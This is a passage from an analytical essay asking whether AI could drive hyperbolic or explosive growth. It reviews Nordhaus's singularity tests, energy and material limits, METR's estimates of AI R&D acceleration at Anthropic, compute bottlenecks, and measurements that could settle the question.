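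These estimates are less precise than they look. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, and call this a "heroic measurement". They estimate that, in business as a whole, machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that lower bound would fall to 0.1 points. So although γ is estimated at 2.85, its true value could easily be well below the threshold or somewhat above it.

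Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to bottlenecks, which economists take far more seriously than AI optimists do. In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of tasks forever, so past data can hardly show which will happen. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task, but eventually falls towards 0.5% a year if people keep 3%.

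### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such an acceleration had already begun. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) models an economy that combines labour with rapidly improving "information capital", such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, capital gradually takes over production and growth speeds up. In one simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model* points out that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes.

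This is not a finite-time singularity, because the growth rate only rises exponentially. Nordhaus defines his singularity as growth of more than 20% a year. He tested six signs of its approach with US data up to about 2015:

| Sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | unclear, close to 1 |
| Productivity growth speeding up | no |
| Capital's share of income rising | yes |
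| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | no |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | yes |
| Hidden gains from computing appearing in other industries | no |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. Extending the recent trend put that date at 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share of all capital. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

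Newer figures slightly weaken the case for a blow-up. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by the economist Alwyn Young that puts the elasticity at 0.4 to 0.5, which would change the result from unclear to no. In Fort and colleagues' data, growth in sales per worker remained roughly flat up to 2021. Capital's share of business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, but at that pace it would not reach 80% until about 2120.

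The rising capital share is also weaker evidence for a singularity than it is in Nordhaus's model. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the share rises because machines take over more tasks, even though the elasticity is far below 1. If automation had stopped in 1950, capital's share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, because better machines would have made the automated tasks ever cheaper.

The tests show fairly clearly that no economic take-off was under way in the 2010s, but they are much less useful for ruling out a later one. Nordhaus extended straight lines, but the process he was testing for starts slowly and then speeds up. The past data also come from machines that could do only some of people's work, so the elasticity could be higher for machines that can do all of it. Productivity growth is probably the best sign to watch, because every version of the theory predicts that it will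 eventually speed up, although other causes could speed it up too.

### Whether infinite output rules a model out

Hakenes and Irmen reject any model that blows up, whatever the data show, because they accept the economist Robert Solow's premise that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg replies that a model need not hold for all time. He adds that economists usually choose equations that exclude explosive growth, so the absence of singularities from their models is partly a result of that choice and not independent evidence against a singularity.

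A simple calculation supports his reply by showing that a ceiling on output can remove the infinity while leaving almost all of the curve intact. Take the hyperbola that starts at 2% growth a year and blows up after 50 years. If output could never exceed a thousand times its present level, it could still follow the curve until 18 days before the singularity. The impossibility of infinite output therefore doesn't rule out the first 49 years of the curve. To dispute those years, a critic has to identify a limit that takes effect much earlier.

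### Energy, materials and the speed of light

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would reach the following limits:

| Limit | Growth in energy use | At a steady 2% a year | Time left on the 50-year hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 60-fold | 205 years | 10 months |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 9,000-fold | 455 years | 2 days |
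| The Sun's entire output | 2 × 10^13-fold | 1,530 years | less than a millisecond |

The first limit matters because waste heat on that scale would warm the planet about as much as the carbon dioxide people have added so far. The limit applies mainly to nuclear power, since solar panels mostly use sunlight the Earth would have absorbed anyway.

Output can also grow without using more energy. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for one computer operation has fallen by a factor of about 10^13 since the 1940s. But some technologies have much less room to improve. The best gas-fired power stations already turn about 60% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so their efficiency cannot double. If food, heating and transport remain essential, they could become the slow tasks that hold back the rest of the economy.

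Materials set a looser limit. People extract about 100 billion tonnes a year, and if that amount grew by 2% a year, they would dig up the entire crust of the Earth in a little under 800 years. Individual metals would run short much sooner, but people can often recycle or replace them.

Expanding into space only postpones the problem, because even at the speed of light the volume within reach grows as the cube of time. Its growth rate after t years is 3/t, which is 2% a year after 150 years but 0.3% after 1,000. After roughly 2,500 years, energy use that kept growing at 2% a year would need the output of every star within reach.

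Knowledge has more room to grow, since it takes up little space. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10^43 bits on what a one-kilogram object one metre in radius can store, which is around 10^19 times all the data the world now stores. The number of useful facts left to discover could be far smaller, but nobody knows how to estimate it.

Limits on how fast output can grow are likely to matter long before these limits on size. On the 50-year hyperbola, output would be ten times today's level five years before the singularity, and growing by 20% a year. Four years later it would be growing by 100% a year, but power stations and mines take years to build.

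The basic growth law shows how much output could grow before the economy reached a maximum growth rate. Since the growth rate is proportional to X^ε, it rises tenfold when X grows by a factor of 10^(1/ε). If the economy could never grow faster than 20% a year, output would increase tenfold as growth rose from 2% to that limit with ε at 1, and a hundredfold with ε at 0.5. Weaker feedback takes longer to reach the limit but allows more growth before then.

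## What recent AI progress shows about complexity and intelligence

Kremer's loop of people and ideas broke when people stopped having more children as they got richer. Wealth kept growing, but it led to more machines rather than more people, and most machines don't invent anything. A tractor does the work of many farmhands but can't help design a better tractor. Countries partly made up for this by training a larger share of their people as researchers, but that share can't keep rising forever.

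AI could close the loop again, because money can buy AI systems that do research. A company buys chips, runs AI systems on them, sells the work and spends the revenue on more chips, while some of the systems help to design their successors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and computing commitments of $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate, so the company is counting on future growth.

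This loop runs through the wider economy, since chips need factories, power stations and paying customers. In a narrower loop that needed only software, AI systems would find better algorithms, the same chips could then run more capable systems, and those systems would find still better algorithms. If AI progress kept speeding up through software alone, that would be strong evidence that intelligence can grow without a more complex society around it. If progress stalled for lack of chips, growth in intelligence would still depend on growth in society's complexity.

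### Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace

The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study, in which METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

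The public part of the estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. The result depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old pace.

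METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. AI still can't make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Outsiders can't check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. That reason is plausible, but with the redactions, the published case depends largely on one index.

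Anthropic has since made a similar claim itself. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI helps to double the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company amended its stock-market filing on 10 November to say that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that models crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Benchmarks can't settle such questions quickly, because they measure a model only after the research behind it is over.

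When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The gap could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors, which would favour a local intelligence explosion of the kind Yudkowsky expects. It could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

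Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than double the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much more:

1. Capability depends on algorithms and on training compute. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Because the size of the speed-up is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
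2. Better algorithms take labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments is fixed, progress grows as the square root of labour. A two- to threefold speed-up then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the present requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure. But self-reports may be too high, especially if people judge by how much code they produce. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that faster coding adds little once other work becomes the bottleneck. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding only doubles their output.

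Cotra's calculation gives some support to the view that complexity slows growth, since a tenfold increase in labour only doubles progress. So far, AI has overcome these steeply diminishing returns by adding labour much faster than any company could by hiring.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, convert METR's figures into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

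That forecast depends only partly on feedback. If progress continued at its recent pace, without accelerating further, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive by the end of 2027. The group's model, which includes the feedback, gives a median of February 2027. The arrival of such a system late in 2027 would therefore not be enough to show that growth was heading for a blow-up.

Others think the group has moved too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports a wider disagreement about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project at more than 50%.

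### Whether software can improve without more chips

Eth and Davidson (2025) studied the software loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. The loop's strength is usually measured by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and software twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much of it. Each doubling of total research then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. If r is 2, for example, a doubling makes software four times as efficient, so research proceeds four times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much research, so it takes half as long. If r is one half, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.

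Eth and Davidson conclude from past efficiency gains that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In the knowledge equation, r is 1/(1 − φ) when λ is 1, so r above 1 means the same as φ above 0. Bloom and colleagues' figures would give an r of about 5 for chips and one third for the whole economy. By these figures, a software loop would overcome diminishing returns if AI research resembles chip design, but not if it resembles the average industry.

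Full automation would also speed up software progress immediately. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes an initial speedup of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. If Cotra is right that algorithms are already improving two to three times as fast as before, progress has reached the bottom of this range while people still do essential parts of the work.

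The main objection to a software-only intelligence explosion is that AI research needs experiments, which require chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI, which draws a comparison with American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. Epoch AI considers this low enough for a software-only explosion to fizzle out. If the same figure held for AI research, and labour and computing power began with equal weight, an unlimited number of AI researchers using a fixed stock of chips could make progress only five or six times as fast.

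Present data can't show whether such a ceiling exists. Under Cotra's assumptions, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes about six times as much labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. With an elasticity of 0.7, it would take about eleven times as much. The twelvefold speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff is compatible with both. The two curves separate clearly only at higher speeds, where one flattens and the other keeps rising.

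Direct estimates of whether labour can replace computing power in AI research are also inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that labour could easily replace computing power when they counted all the computing power used for research, but could hardly replace it at all when they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. Which estimate applies depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

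*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* objects that all such estimates are static. They describe how labour and chips combine at one moment, while an explosion depends on how each round of progress changes the next. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips supports more experiments. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that many measured gains may come from a few innovations that matter most at large scale. Experiments that use little compute would be a poor way to find these. The Epoch AI article also suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data.

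### Whether the curves are hyperbolic

A doubled pace is still exponential growth if it stays at the new level. To tell a hyperbola from an exponential, one needs a record of how the growth rate itself has changed. METR has estimated how long a human programmer would take over the longest tasks that each model can complete. Understanding AI lists these results:

| Model | Release | Task length | Doubling time since the model above |
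|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The doubling time for the length of software tasks that models can finish has fallen, so a single exponential fits badly, but a pure hyperbola fits worse. A hyperbola through GPT-4 and o1 reaches infinity in February 2025, one through o1 and GPT-5 in October 2025, and one through the last two models in April 2026. All three dates have passed without a model that can finish software tasks of unlimited length.

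Weaker feedback remains possible. In the basic growth law, one divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the singularity. For the three intervals in the table, it is 9.1, 5.3 and 4.3 months. A line through the first and last values reaches zero in mid-2027, and a line through the last two reaches it about a year later. Three values are far too few for a forecast, and two successive exponentials fit about as well. *METR Time Horizons* describes the record that way, with the doubling time falling from seven months to about 3.5 months for models released since 2024. It adds that the change could be an artefact of METR's choice of tasks, which all involve coding.

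An infinite task length would also mean little, because a model that can finish tasks of any length could still have quite ordinary abilities otherwise.

AI revenue growth has also accelerated, but this is not evidence of hyperbolic growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. When two companies grow exponentially at different steady rates, their combined growth rate rises as the faster one makes up more of the total, but it never exceeds the faster company's rate.

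The speed-up that Lifland and colleagues track offers a cleaner test. One version of their model assumes an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If the index behind these figures rises with the logarithm of capability, the two values lead to different futures depending on the growth law:

| Growth law for capability | Speed-up in May 2027 | Speed-up in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
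| Exponential from now on | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Double exponential | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Blow-up in early 2028 | 2.9 | 10 |

METR's margins of error are so wide that the figures for May would hardly distinguish the last two curves. The figures for November 2027 could, unless limits on chips or the difficulty of finding new ideas had already slowed growth.

### Ordinary growth in the rest of the economy

The rest of society shows no comparable acceleration. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate, partly because companies were investing heavily in AI. That is fast for the United States, but spending on data centres adds to output whether or not AI makes anyone else more productive. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses is a better guide to productivity, and it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, about the average since the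 Second World War.

This is what one would expect if growth in intelligence and growth in social complexity are separate processes. AI companies improve their models through their own feedback, while firms, laws and supply chains change at their usual speed. The same figures also fit a single process with a long delay. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they regard as transformative but normal. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and productivity rose only afterwards.

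A simpler reason for the delay is that the AI industry is still small. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, about 0.2% of US GDP. If it kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach roughly 2% after one year and 20% after two. Growth on that scale would show up in the national figures, even though some customers are abroad and some of the revenue replaces other spending. The industry's small size can therefore explain the delay for only a few years, after which either AI's revenue growth slows or its effects appear elsewhere.

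The delay could last longer in work that involves physical objects. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Cotra suggests that many people who expect very capable AI soon but worry little about it also expect it to transform the world slowly. She measures the speed of change by asking how many years of progress, at the pace of the last two decades, fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI did all their intellectual work. An early acceleration in these fields might not show up in productivity figures because new materials and machines take time to reach the market.

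### Uniform networks and crowds of agents

Whether the structure of AI systems is evidence that complexity and intelligence grow by separate processes depends on which part of the definition of complexity one counts. A large language model consists mostly of one kind of layer, repeated many times. Developers have made models far more capable by adding layers, widening them and training them on more data, with few new kinds of part. If complexity means the number of different parts, intelligence has risen much faster than complexity. If it means the number of links, the two have risen together, because a larger network has many more connections.

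The networks also depend on an elaborate industry for chips, power and data. If scale is the main source of capability, as Epoch AI's argument about scale-dependent innovations suggests, then the networks have become more intelligent partly because their supply chain has become more complex, even though the networks themselves are uniform.

Results from large groups of AI agents suggest that organisation matters. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours, which is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent working continuously. Adding agents does not automatically save that much time. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second research team may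 repeat the work of the first, and that a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. The agents had to divide the problem, avoid duplicating one another's work and combine their results.

The run shows that a large group can work quickly on a hard problem, but not that the group had an ability its members lacked. To test that, researchers would have to give one agent the same total computing power and as much time as it needed. If the agent also found the proof, organisation had only made the work faster. If it got stuck however long it worked, organisation had added an ability that a single agent of that kind lacked.

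Such an experiment should also vary the roles within the group. Ten thousand copies of one model form a large group but not a very complex one. If identical copies did as well as a team with specialised roles and several levels of management, the number of copies would explain the result. If the specialised team solved more problems with the same computing power, greater complexity would have produced greater intelligence.

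### Measurements for the coming years

Several measurements could separate the two views:

| Measurement | Result favouring separate processes | Result favouring one process |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress while computing power grows at its old pace | keeps speeding up | slows until more chips arrive |
| Lead of the fastest AI company | widens | competitors catch up within months |
| One agent and many agents with equal computing power | one agent solves as much, given time | teams with different roles solve more |
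| Batteries, materials and robotics | little change while AI races ahead | progress speeds up after a delay |
| Productivity growth | stays near 2% as AI revenue multiplies | rises as AI revenue multiplies |

Measurements of AI itself are more informative than economic measurements. AI that far surpassed human researchers would probably change industry on either view, so a late rise in productivity would not show that AI progress and industrial change had been one process all along. Computing power provides the clearest test, because only the software loop, not the wider one, could continue without new factories.

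Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure, and Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of the company's benchmarks. Scores near the maximum level off even if the models keep improving, so an apparent slowdown in the index could be due to the tests' upper limit. Researchers will need harder tasks, and probably direct records of how much labour and computing power each improvement takes, before they can treat a flattening curve as evidence that AI has reached an inflection point.
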